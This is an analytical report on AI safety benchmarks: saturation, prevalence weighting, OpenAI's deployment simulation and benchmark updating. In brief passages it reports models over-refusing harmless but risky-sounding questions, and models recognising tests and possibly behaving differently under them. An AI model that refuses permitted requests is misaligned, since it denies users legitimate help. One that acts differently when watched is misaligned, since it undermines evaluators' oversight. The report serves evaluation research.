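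- **Age.** The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those up to two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years. The trend in the index was not statistically significant, although the abstract states that saturation increases with age. In a regression that included several properties at once, age was one of the two most consistent predictors.
- **Size.** The other consistent predictor was the number of items, with less saturation in larger tests. Part of this result follows from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error and a lower index for the same scores.
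- **Answer format.** Benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than those with fixed choices. This matters for safety because generation tests are open-ended.
- **Authorship.** Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Crowdsourced ones were more saturated, but they were also older.

Little of the study is about safety tests in particular. Its 60 benchmarks include AIR-BENCH 2024, but the main areas it lists are knowledge, reasoning, languages, coding, long texts, factual accuracy and tasks for AI agents. Most of these tests have correct answers that don't depend on a content policy. A maths benchmark can saturate because models have learned to solve its problems, but a safety benchmark can also saturate because developers trained their models to refuse requests that take a familiar form.

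### New prompts for a saturated leaderboard

One way to test whether a high safety score reflects a general ability is to write new prompts about the same harms. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested 24 models this way in *SSP-Bench*. The models' safety scores spanned 14.1 points on aiXamine, an existing leaderboard the three researchers had helped build, and 47.7 points on the new prompts.

A language model wrote the prompts from a database of real incidents involving AI. Three small models answered them, and the results guided the next round of writing towards prompts that were neither too easy nor too hard. Deniz and colleagues then tried the prompts on a second group of models and selected the most useful prompts, giving the most weight to those that about half of the models handled safely, because these distinguish best between models. The 24 models in the final comparison were not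 used in this selection.

Choosing prompts that separate models widens the range of scores, but this last selection step explains only part of the result. The final set separated 94% of model pairs by more than one point, while a random selection from the generated prompts separated 85%. However, feedback from the three small models had already shaped the generated prompts.

It is less clear that the old and new scores measure the same thing. They show almost no rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, is −0.02). Deniz and colleagues trace this to the old score, which averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two use the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation classifier. When the old score includes only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rises to 0.67.

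Saturation can explain why two of the nine tests have so much influence. When most models score close together on the refusal tests, a moderate difference on another test can change the models' ranking. The Qwen 3.5 models scored about 42% on the OpenAI moderation test. If all nine tests count equally, scoring 50 points lower on one test reduces the average by 5.6 points, about 40% of the total range of 14.1 points.

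Deniz and colleagues attribute the low moderation scores to frequent refusals, which leave little text for a classifier to flag. This explanation is puzzling, because a refusal contains nothing harmful and should pass. The score may count something other than harmful text, such as missing answers.

The five Qwen 3.5 models also have a large effect on the correlation. They are the five lowest-ranked models on the old leaderboard but rank between third and sixth on the new prompts. The correlation, recalculated from the published scores, is −0.10 for all 24 models and +0.26 without these five. One family of models therefore accounts for much of the effect of mixing different kinds of tests here, although mixing them is a real problem.

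The size of the new range is also uncertain. Deniz and colleagues used an OpenAI safety classifier as the main grader and Meta's LlamaGuard 4 as a check. The table shows eight of the models, and its last two columns give the two graders' results from a separate comparison.

| Model | Old leaderboard | New prompts, main results | Grader comparison: OpenAI classifier | Grader comparison: LlamaGuard 4 |
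|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Phi-4 | 99.0 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 96.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.6 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8 | 51.7 | 26.3 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 85.5 | 13.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85.6 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.9 |

*Percentage of responses that the grader counted as safe.*

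The second and third columns of scores should agree, because they use the same benchmark and the same grader. They do agree for the best models, but Gemma 3 27B has 85.5% in one and 13.5% in the other. At least one set of figures must come from a different selection of prompts or contain an error. In the grader comparison, the scores of the 20 models span 86 points with the OpenAI classifier and 25 with LlamaGuard 4.

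The graders put the models in nearly the same order in that comparison, but they apply different policies. LlamaGuard 4 has no category for harassment, toxicity or manipulation and tends to label such responses safe, which raises the scores it gives. All the reported ranges are wider than 14.1 points, so the new prompts seem to separate the models better, but how much better depends on which policy the grader should apply.

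People confirmed that most of the prompts ask for something harmful. Two annotators independently labelled 200 of the prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline, and agreed on 93.5% of them. Their labels support the claim that a model should refuse the prompts, but don't test whether the graders judged the responses correctly.

### A solved problem or an easy test

Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery of the task.

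The high scores on OpenAI's standard set seem to reflect both safer models and an easy test. The company's recent models almost always handled the set's requests safely, which is an improvement if earlier models complied with many of them. But o4-mini's score of 0.724 on threatening hate shows that longer, harder conversations could still produce violations.

New prompts can help decide between the two explanations. If a model scores 99% on an old test and about the same on new prompts of the same kind, it has probably learned something general. If its score drops sharply, it may have learned the form of the old prompts, or the new ones may be harder. On the new prompts in *SSP-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept its score of 99.3%, while GPT-4o's fell from 97.3% to 68.0%.

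A model that refuses almost anything suspicious will saturate a safety benchmark, even on new prompts, without having learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues also asked the models harmless questions that sound risky. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only 67.8% of them, the lowest share of all 24 models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered every one, but it handled only 55.5% of the harmful prompts safely.

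Failure rates of 0.1% and 1% correspond to scores of 0.999 and 0.990, and a test with 200 prompts would rarely distinguish them. Over a million such requests, however, they would produce 1,000 and 10,000 unsafe responses, respectively. For severe harms, a benchmark can therefore saturate long before the problem is solved.

### Saturated tests as regression checks

A test that can't show further improvement can still show that a new model has become worse. Software developers rerun old tests after each change for the same reason, although they expect the program to pass all of them.

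Saturated tests are well suited to detecting regressions because two models rarely get different results on the same prompt. If the old model passed every prompt, six failures by the new one are enough for a significant result. On a harder test, two models might get different results on 40 prompts because both are inconsistent, and the new model would have to do worse on at least 27 of those for the difference to be significant.

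The test still has to be large enough to detect a decline. Suppose a new model fails 5% of the time on prompts that the old one always passed. With 200 prompts, there is a 94% chance of at least six failures. With 53, the estimated size of OpenAI's extremism set, the chance is 5%. The extremism set could miss a serious decline most of the time. GPT-5.5's four failures therefore deserve a follow-up with more conversations, even though they aren't statistically significant.

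Evaluators can also combine results from several saturated tests. Scores on OpenAI's tests with images remain close to the ceiling. GPT-5.5 Instant scored between 0.969 and 0.990 in the four categories, and OpenAI considered the declines from GPT-5.3 Instant to have low statistical significance. But GPT-5.5 Instant scored lowest of the four Instant models in every category. If all four models were equally safe and the categories were independent, a particular model would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing so. A single test on the combined results would be more sensitive than four separate ones.

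Saturated tests can show whether new models still handle simple requests, which is a reason to keep publishing the results. OpenAI's April and May 2026 results for disallowed text requests come from the Production Benchmarks, so readers can't use them to check the simpler requests in the standard set. A failure on a plain request for hateful text would arguably be more worrying than one in a conversation chosen for its difficulty, because any user could cause it without special effort.

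A regression check has to follow the current policy, or it will flag behaviour that the developer now allows. If a model has seen the test items in training, it may also pass them while doing worse on similar requests. Developers can guard against this by keeping part of the set private and occasionally adding new prompts of the same difficulty, though neither step prevents saturation.

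## How often each harm occurs in real use

A benchmark's overall score is a weighted sum of its category scores, so a different mix of categories can reverse the ranking of two models even though neither model has changed. If a benchmark doesn't state weights, the number of prompts in each category determines them, so a category with twice as many prompts counts twice as much.

Researchers have made two main attempts to match the weights to real use. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rates by how common each harm is in a public collection of chats. OpenAI has a new model answer recent ChatGPT conversations and counts the violations. OpenAI's method has more evidence to support it, because the company has compared the method's predictions with what happened after release. However, the method has missed some large increases.

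### Two models that change places

Yu and colleagues took refusal rates for 20 models from AIR-BENCH 2024, in which a refusal counts as the safe answer. The table gives the rates for two models from 2024. The last column shows how common each harm is in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024.

| Category | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B | Prevalence in WildChat |
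|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.900 | 0.05% |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.14% |
| Violence or extremism | 0.828 | 0.793 | 0.79% |
| Sexual content | 0.688 | 0.802 | 5.93% |

If the four categories count equally, Claude 3 Opus scores 0.851 and Llama 3 8B scores 0.829. With WildChat's proportions, the score for Claude 3 Opus is

(0.05 × 0.978 + 0.14 × 0.910 + 0.79 × 0.828 + 5.93 × 0.688) / 6.91 = 0.711

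The same calculation gives Llama 3 8B 0.802, so it is now clearly ahead. Sexual content makes up 86% of the WildChat mix, and it is the only category in which Llama 3 8B refused more often. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, Llama 3 8B moves ahead once sexual content exceeds 37% of the total.

Weighting by prevalence can change how models rank on the overall score, as the example shows, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking. It does preserve the ranking within a single category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number.

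### Failures per million requests

Yu and colleagues estimate how often users would meet each kind of failure:

Expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

If a model failed 1% of the time in every category, its four benchmark scores would be identical, but the expected number of failures in real use would differ between categories by a factor of more than 100. The table also gives the result for Claude 3 Haiku, the paper's main example.

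| Category | Failures per million at a 1% failure rate | Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate | Claude 3 Haiku's expected failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5 | 0.978 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 14 | 0.951 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 79 | 0.848 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 593 | 0.806 | 11,500 |

Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but it would produce almost ten times as many failures involving sexual content. (The paper's main text swaps the results for these two categories. Its appendix has them the right way round.)

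These are failures per million conversations only if each conversation contains one request. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether their category figures count conversations or turns (a turn is one user message and its reply). WildChat conversations have about 2.5 turns on average, so if the figures count turns, a million conversations would contain about 2.5 times as many failures.

A more serious problem for toxicity is that Yu and colleagues leave out harassment. WildChat lists it separately from hate, with a prevalence of 0.70%, whereas AIR-BENCH puts it under "Hate/Toxicity". Including harassment would raise the prevalence of the AIR-BENCH category from 0.14% to between 0.70% and 0.84%, depending on how many texts count as both hate and harassment. At a 1% failure rate, there would be 70 to 84 failures per million instead of 14.

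The formula also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests in a category as on the benchmark's prompts. AIR-BENCH prompts ask for something harmful, while a classifier may flag a real message as sexual or violent because it contains a scene from a novel. The failure rate on the benchmark's prompts may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on flagged messages, even if the category has the same name.

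Yu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the WildChat data and don't claim that their estimates are precise. Their broader point, that exposure can be very unequal even when benchmark scores are equal, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Who used WildChat

Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 9, 2023, to May 1, 2024, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The public dataset has about 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Of those addresses, 22% were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% began with a request for creative writing or help with writing, and 7% began with a request about coding.

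Several features of the service could have distorted the mix of harms. Many users probably worked in IT, and others came from Reddit forums where someone had posted the link. Users didn't need an account, and Zhao and colleagues think this may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own name. A few people also made many similar requests. One jailbreak prompt for erotic stories appears 3,903 times in the data, sent by only 211 users.

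The proportions of each harm differ in other collections. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat but 0.53% in Open Assistant, a collection of crowdsourced prompts. In Open Assistant, sexual content was rarer than self-harm. When the same four categories are weighted by their proportions in Open Assistant, Claude 3 Opus scores 0.866 and Llama 3 8B scores 0.829, which restores the original order. Neither collection is a random sample of chatbot use, so we can't tell from them which model is safer in practice.

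The prevalence figures also depend on the classifier. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns, but only 3.73% were flagged by both it and OpenAI's classifier. When Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one of the two had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier misses a lot of toxic text. Detoxify put identity attacks at 0.38%, while OpenAI's classifier put hate at 0.14%. The two categories are defined differently, but an evaluator who used Detoxify's figure would give this kind of abuse almost three times as much weight.

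### How OpenAI estimates rates in ChatGPT

OpenAI avoids setting category weights by sampling real conversations, in which each harm already has its natural share. The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, is the subject of a June 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. It removes identifying details and keeps each conversation up to that message.
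2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the answer for each type of violation.
4. OpenAI takes the share of flagged answers as its estimate for all similar traffic. If the grader flags 56 of 100,000 answers for harassment, the estimated rate is 0.056%.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to the new model's real answers and compares the results.

Models are also less likely to recognise this approach as a test. They often recognise ordinary tests and may respond differently to them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each of several traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. The traditional tests covered coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour, not toxicity, so the difference might be smaller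 for toxicity prompts taken from real chats.

OpenAI used traffic from GPT-5.4 Thinking to estimate that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns, or about one in 1,800, would potentially violate its harassment policy. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the estimate covers the model alone, without ChatGPT's other safeguards.

OpenAI describes the method as experimental and warns of "temporal drifts" in both the traffic and its own processing and grading. It also says the estimates are sometimes significantly biased, because answers regenerated by GPT-5.4 Thinking had different violation rates from the same model's real answers.

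### Predictions compared with real traffic

The best test so far used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. OpenAI initially estimated that 46.6 of every 100,000 outputs would violate the harassment policy. After the release, but before looking at the real results, the researchers improved the simulation and revised their forecasts. The table compares the revised forecasts with the rates in about 700,000 conversations.

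| Violations per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecasts were mostly of roughly the right size, but they were too low for five of the six categories. For harassment, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the forecast. The revised forecast was also further from the real rate than the first one.

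The forecast of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 therefore isn't good evidence of an improvement on GPT-5.4's measured rate of 63.4. If the forecast is too low by the same proportion as the two forecasts for GPT-5.4 were, the real rate would be between 76 and 97. OpenAI may have reduced this bias since then, but a forecast for one model still isn't comparable with a measurement for another.

The method is better at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three model releases, 13 violation rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. The Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, did so for seven. For changes of any size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Production Benchmarks in 16. Two of the three models had already been released when the researchers ran the simulations, so only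 the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowing the outcome.

Williams and colleagues had also expected the simulation to predict better than assuming that nothing changes. It did so for 11 of the 20 behaviours they tracked in GPT-5.4, but not on average. They explain that many rates barely changed between the two models, which made that assumption hard to beat.

Three of the Production Benchmarks' six misses were on extremism, where the models passed every test conversation. The test therefore showed no difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the measured rate in ChatGPT rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. This is direct evidence that a model can get worse in real use while its score on a saturated test stays perfect.

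The results for emotional reliance are more troubling. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's simulated conversations (0.985 compared with 0.953), which suggested that violations would become less common, but in real traffic they became about 2.5 times as common. The two measurements had different users and graders, and users may also have started more conversations involving emotional reliance.

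The published comparison between tests and traffic depends on when OpenAI ran the tests. Williams and colleagues credit the Production Benchmarks with predicting the rise in hate in traffic from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, because the failure rate for hate rose from 2.1% to 5.7% in the March 2026 results. In the April results, GPT-5.2's failure rate is 7.3%, so the same test would have predicted a fall.

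### Changes in the mix since 2025

The measured rates also show how quickly the mix of violations in ChatGPT can change. Williams and colleagues report rates for nine categories of disallowed content, which the table groups under four models.

| Violations per 100,000 turns | GPT-5, Aug–Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1, Nov–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 43.4 | 108.4 | 73.8 | 102.4 |
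| Help with wrongdoing | 66.2 | 43.3 | 38.1 | 27.3 |
| Sexual content, adults | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| The other four categories | 15.8 | 28.2 | 24.4 | 34.3 |

*Sums of the published category rates. An answer can count in more than one category.*

Hate and harassment rose from 22% of these violations under GPT-5 to 37% under GPT-5.4, while help with wrongdoing fell from 34% to 10%. A benchmark that weighted each harm by its autumn 2025 rate would have been out of date by the following spring.

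These figures reflect changes in both the models and the requests. The results for sexual content help separate the two. In simulations using conversations from GPT-5.1's period, GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content in 37.8 of 100,000 turns, a lower rate than GPT-5.1's, so the simulation predicted a fall. The real rate instead rose to 88.7 per 100,000, the only large change that the simulation predicted in the wrong direction.

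For the later comparison with GPT-5.4, the researchers apparently reran GPT-5.2 on conversations from the period when GPT-5.2 was in use, and the simulated rate was 100.3. If so, the same model produced more than twice as many violations because the conversations were different, although the two sets were only weeks apart. Users may have made more sexual requests, or GPT-5.2's earlier replies may have steered the conversations toward sexual content.

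Rates also vary while a model stays in use. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates differed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes adjusts a model's instructions after release, which could explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent traffic, which would reduce the problem but leave fewer conversations for measuring rare harms.

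### Severity

Prevalence measures how often a harm occurs, not how bad it is. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content about nine times as often as sexual content involving minors (110.2 and 12.3 per 100,000). Weighting by prevalence alone would make disallowed sexual content about nine times as important, which few people would accept.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying by severity as well:

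Expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

Court awards provide a price for each copyright violation. For a chatbot with 1,000 daily users, one estimate puts the expected cost of violations at about $10,000 a year. But the awards used in that estimate range from about $345 to $2.9 million, so the expected cost could be anywhere from $100 to $1 million. Uncertainty about severity can therefore matter far more than a small difference in failure rates.

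Toxicity has no obvious equivalent of a court award, so someone has to choose the severity weights. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Publishing the category scores separately would let readers apply their own weights.

### Rare harms and grader errors

Measuring how often rare harms occur requires large samples. GPT-5.4's self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns corresponds to about 26 cases in 700,000 turns, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 5.4. Harassment is more common, but its rise from 56.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 to 63.4 in GPT-5.4 is small. Evaluators would need about 1.7 million turns per model for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

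If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for this in the final estimate. This works only if developers know which conversations are risky, so they still need tests built around severe harms.

False alarms matter even more when violations are this rare. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 2,000, it would give a harassment rate of 0.05% for a model that produced no harassment, which is close to OpenAI's estimate of 0.056% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has validated its graders, but outsiders would need the graders' false alarm rates to know how much of that estimate is actual harassment.

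### New uses and private data

Past conversations can't include requests for features that don't exist yet. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model's abilities suddenly expanded. OpenAI's samples also leave out business accounts, the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. Harms concentrated in any of these could be more common than estimated.

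In the simulation, the new model writes only the last answer, as in OpenAI's older tests with fixed conversations, so the simulation can't show how that model would influence a long conversation. This might help explain the low forecast for emotional reliance. But simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, and the researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real versions of ChatGPT.

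Outsiders can't repeat any of this because the conversations are private, but they can use WildChat instead. In an OpenAI test of this approach, Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the violation rates with those in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

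With an average error of this size, evaluators can tell common harms from rare ones but can't set precise category weights. If they overestimate one harm by a factor of 2.4 and underestimate another by the same factor, the ratio between the two is wrong by a factor of almost six. In a larger comparison with five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for behaviours linked to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

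Toxicity is one of the easier harms for outsiders to study this way, because OpenAI's graders for disallowed content don't need the model's private reasoning, unlike its graders for deception. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that AI companies check newer public datasets against their private traffic, so that others know how far to trust those datasets.

OpenAI could also publish its own estimates more regularly. Its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant and its August card for the update to GPT-5.6 list only the difficult conversations under disallowed content, with no estimate for representative traffic.

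## Updating a benchmark without losing comparison over time

Developers can keep a benchmark current by replacing prompts, relabelling texts or adding categories, but each change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If they test a new model only on the new version, the difference between its score and an older model's score on the old version reflects changes in both the model and the test. A bridging study separates the two effects by running the same models on both versions with the same grader.

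The bridging study for AIR-BENCH measured how much the update itself changed scores. Fourteen unchanged models scored 0.06 lower on average on the new version than on the old one. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.03, so no single correction can convert old scores into new ones.

### How a bridging study works

Suppose model A took the old version of a test and its successor, model B, took the new one. The difference between their scores has two parts:

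S_new(B) − S_old(A) = [S_new(B) − S_new(A)] + [S_new(A) − S_old(A)]

The first bracket compares the two models on the same test. The second shows how the new test changes model A's score. The only extra result evaluators need to calculate both is model A's score on the new version.

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.69 on the old version of AIR-BENCH and 0.49 on the new one. If its successor scores 0.55 on the new version, it is 0.06 better than V3.2. With only V3.2's old score for comparison, the successor would look 0.14 worse, because that comparison ignores the 0.20 drop caused by the new test alone.

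If a company has withdrawn model A, evaluators can instead run model B on the old version of the benchmark. This requires the old prompts and the old grader, which may also be unavailable, as the Perspective API will be after 2026. A bridging study is therefore easiest to do when the benchmark is updated.

### The old and new versions of AIR-BENCH

Naphade and colleagues ran all 14 models on both versions in English, using GPT-5.4-mini as the grader for both. The table ranks only 12 models, leaving out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.00 on both versions. On the new version, at least, those scores came from the providers' filters.

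| Model | AIR-BENCH 2024 | AIR-BENCH Live | Change | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | 1 → 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 | 2 → 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 | 4 → 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 5 → 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 | 6 → 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 7 → 6 |
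| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 8 → 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 | 9 → 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.14 | 10 → 11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 11 → 9 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 12 → 12 |

Some of the small changes may be due to chance. The new version has 670 English prompts, so each score has a 95% margin of error of up to about 0.04. The drops for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are far too large to be due to chance.

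The average fall is a poor guide to how much any one model's score will change. Without the two blocked models, the average fall is 0.07. If a model outside the study behaved like these 12, its change could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.24 and +0.10. In the earlier example, adding the published average of 0.06 to the successor's 0.55 would give 0.61, and the successor would still wrongly appear worse than DeepSeek V3.2. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor has to include that predecessor in the bridging study.

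Some comparisons between models depend on the benchmark version, even with a bridge between versions. Kimi K2 leads Grok 4.3 by 0.07 on the old prompts and trails it by 0.10 on the new ones. Both results can be correct, because the two versions use different kinds of prompts to elicit harmful content.

The old scores don't fit Naphade and colleagues' statement that the largest drops were among the most compliant models. Kimi K2 had the second-highest old score in the table. Mistral Large was by far the most compliant model on both versions, but its score fell by only half as much as DeepSeek V3.2's.

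Data leakage is another possible explanation, because the old prompts have been public since 2024. The three models from that year (GPT-4o and the two Llama models) fell by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.09 for the other nine. However, Kimi K2 and the two DeepSeek models account for most of that difference, so it may reflect how those companies train their models rather than leakage.

The study also combines two changes to the test. Naphade and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the 314 old categories, and the new version apparently also includes the 21 new categories. This hardly matters for DeepSeek V3.2. Even if it had failed every prompt in the new categories, it would have scored only 0.52 on the old ones, so at least 0.17 of the drop in its score comes from the rewritten prompts.

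For the average of the 12 models, the same calculation puts the effect of rewriting between 0.03 and 0.10. The new categories could therefore explain anywhere from none to more than half of the average fall. Reporting the score on the 314 shared categories separately would show how much they explain.

The grader may also be less accurate on one version than the other. Half of the new prompts begin with an appeal to authority, and models may answer these in a different style.

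### Fixed anchor items beside new hidden ones

Developers can keep some items in every version of a benchmark so that evaluators can compare models across versions. Exam boards use such anchor items to compare candidates who took different versions of an exam. If evaluators tested model A on the first version and model B on the second, they can compare the two on the anchor items without running either model again, as long as they have the results for each item.

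The number of anchors limits how precise the comparison can be. Suppose a benchmark keeps 200 anchor prompts, on which model A scores 0.80 and model B 0.86. If the two results are independent, the 95% margin for the difference is about 0.07, so model B may not be better. About 1,200 anchors would reduce the margin to 0.03.

Anchors also go out of date, because they have to stay the same and models may see them in training. One developer told Li and colleagues that a prompt stops being valid once he shares it with anyone. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes.

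Benchmark developers can keep the anchors secret, or publish half and watch for a growing gap between scores on the two halves. But a company can see even secret prompts when evaluators send them to a model through its service. Akhtar and colleagues suggest rotating hidden subsets. For example, a benchmark developer might divide the hidden items into four parts and replace the oldest part with each release.

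If each release replaced the oldest quarter of the hidden items, neighbouring versions would share three quarters of them, but after four releases none of the original items would remain. Comparing the first version with the fifth would then require a chain of four links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.015, the standard error of the whole chain is 0.03. Links between neighbouring versions therefore become less useful over long periods, so a small permanent set of anchor items is worth keeping despite its age.

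### Relabelling old items under current rules

When a content policy changes, developers have to relabel the affected items, but they should keep the old labels. In a detection test, they can then score a model's stored answers against both sets of labels, and any difference between the two scores comes from the labels.

Relabelling posts by hand is the most laborious part of an update. If three people label each post, 10,000 posts require 30,000 judgments. Developers can reduce this work by searching for the kinds of posts the new rule mentions, relabelling those, and relabelling only a random sample of the rest. They can then use the sample to estimate how many affected posts the search missed.

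New annotators would change some labels even if they used the old labeling guide. Developers can measure this by asking the new annotators to relabel some of the items with the old guide. If 20% of labels change under the new guide and 8% change when the same people use the old one, only about 12 percentage points of the change are due to the new guide.

### Dated versions and the example of AILuminate

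Readers can use a version number to see which scores are directly comparable. For a generation test, the version has to cover the prompts, the policy, the grader and the settings. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends testing models over time on locked versions as well as developing dynamic benchmarks. Keeping old versions usable requires storage, computing power and continued access to the grader.

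The non-profit association MLCommons has released several versions of its safety benchmark, AILuminate. It released version 0.5 in 2024 and used the feedback to build version 1.0, which it launched that December. At the launch, its working group planned to keep updating the benchmark, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025).

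By 2026 the safety test covered English, French and Chinese. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models for the whole family of benchmarks, which also includes jailbreak tests.

Version numbers do not always make clear what a benchmark covers. MLCommons describes a "Safety v1.0" benchmark that covers English and French, although MLCommons added French in version 1.1. A reader who sees a score for "version 1.0" would need the language and date of the test to know what the score measured.

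For each language, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts, which developers can use to find weaknesses in their models, and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. If a model does much better on the public set than on the private one, its developers may have trained it on the public prompts or on very similar ones.

MLCommons grades most models relative to a reference system. A model is "Very Good" if it produces less than half as many violating responses as the reference, "Good" if it produces between half and 1.5 times as many, "Fair" between 1.5 and three times, and "Poor" above three times. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit instead of a relative one, and requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses violate the standard, or fewer than 12 on a set of 12,000 prompts.

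Relative grades can stay the same when a benchmark gets harder. Suppose the reference fails 2% of the prompts and a model fails 0.8%. If a harder version doubles both rates, the model still fails 0.4 times as often as the reference and stays "Very Good". But if MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer system that fails 1% of the old prompts, the unchanged model would drop to "Good".

The AIR-BENCH results show that updating a benchmark may not affect all models' scores equally. Suppose the failure rate is one minus the AIR-BENCH score and Llama 3.3 70B is the reference. Kimi K2's failure rate is 0.49 times the reference rate on the old version and 1.06 times on the new one, so its rating would fall from "Very Good" to "Good". With DeepSeek V3.2 as the reference, Kimi K2 would be rated "Good" on both versions.

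To stay comparable with AILuminate, MLCommons's draft jailbreak benchmark keeps the same hazard categories and grading method, and measures how far a system's safety drops from its baseline when the prompts become adversarial. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that safety fell in every model tested this way, although several had been rated "Good" or "Very Good" under normal conditions. Each system was tested under both conditions, so differences between models can't explain the drop.

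### When to retire a test

AI safety has no agreed rules for retiring a benchmark. Li and colleagues propose that universities and companies agree on such rules together. They name three possible reasons to update or retire a test:

- the top models have saturated it
- the meaning of harm has changed
- its items differ systematically from real inputs

A saturated test can still be used to check for regressions. Outdated labels, however, need to be corrected, and if the inputs have changed, the benchmark needs new prompts or category weights.

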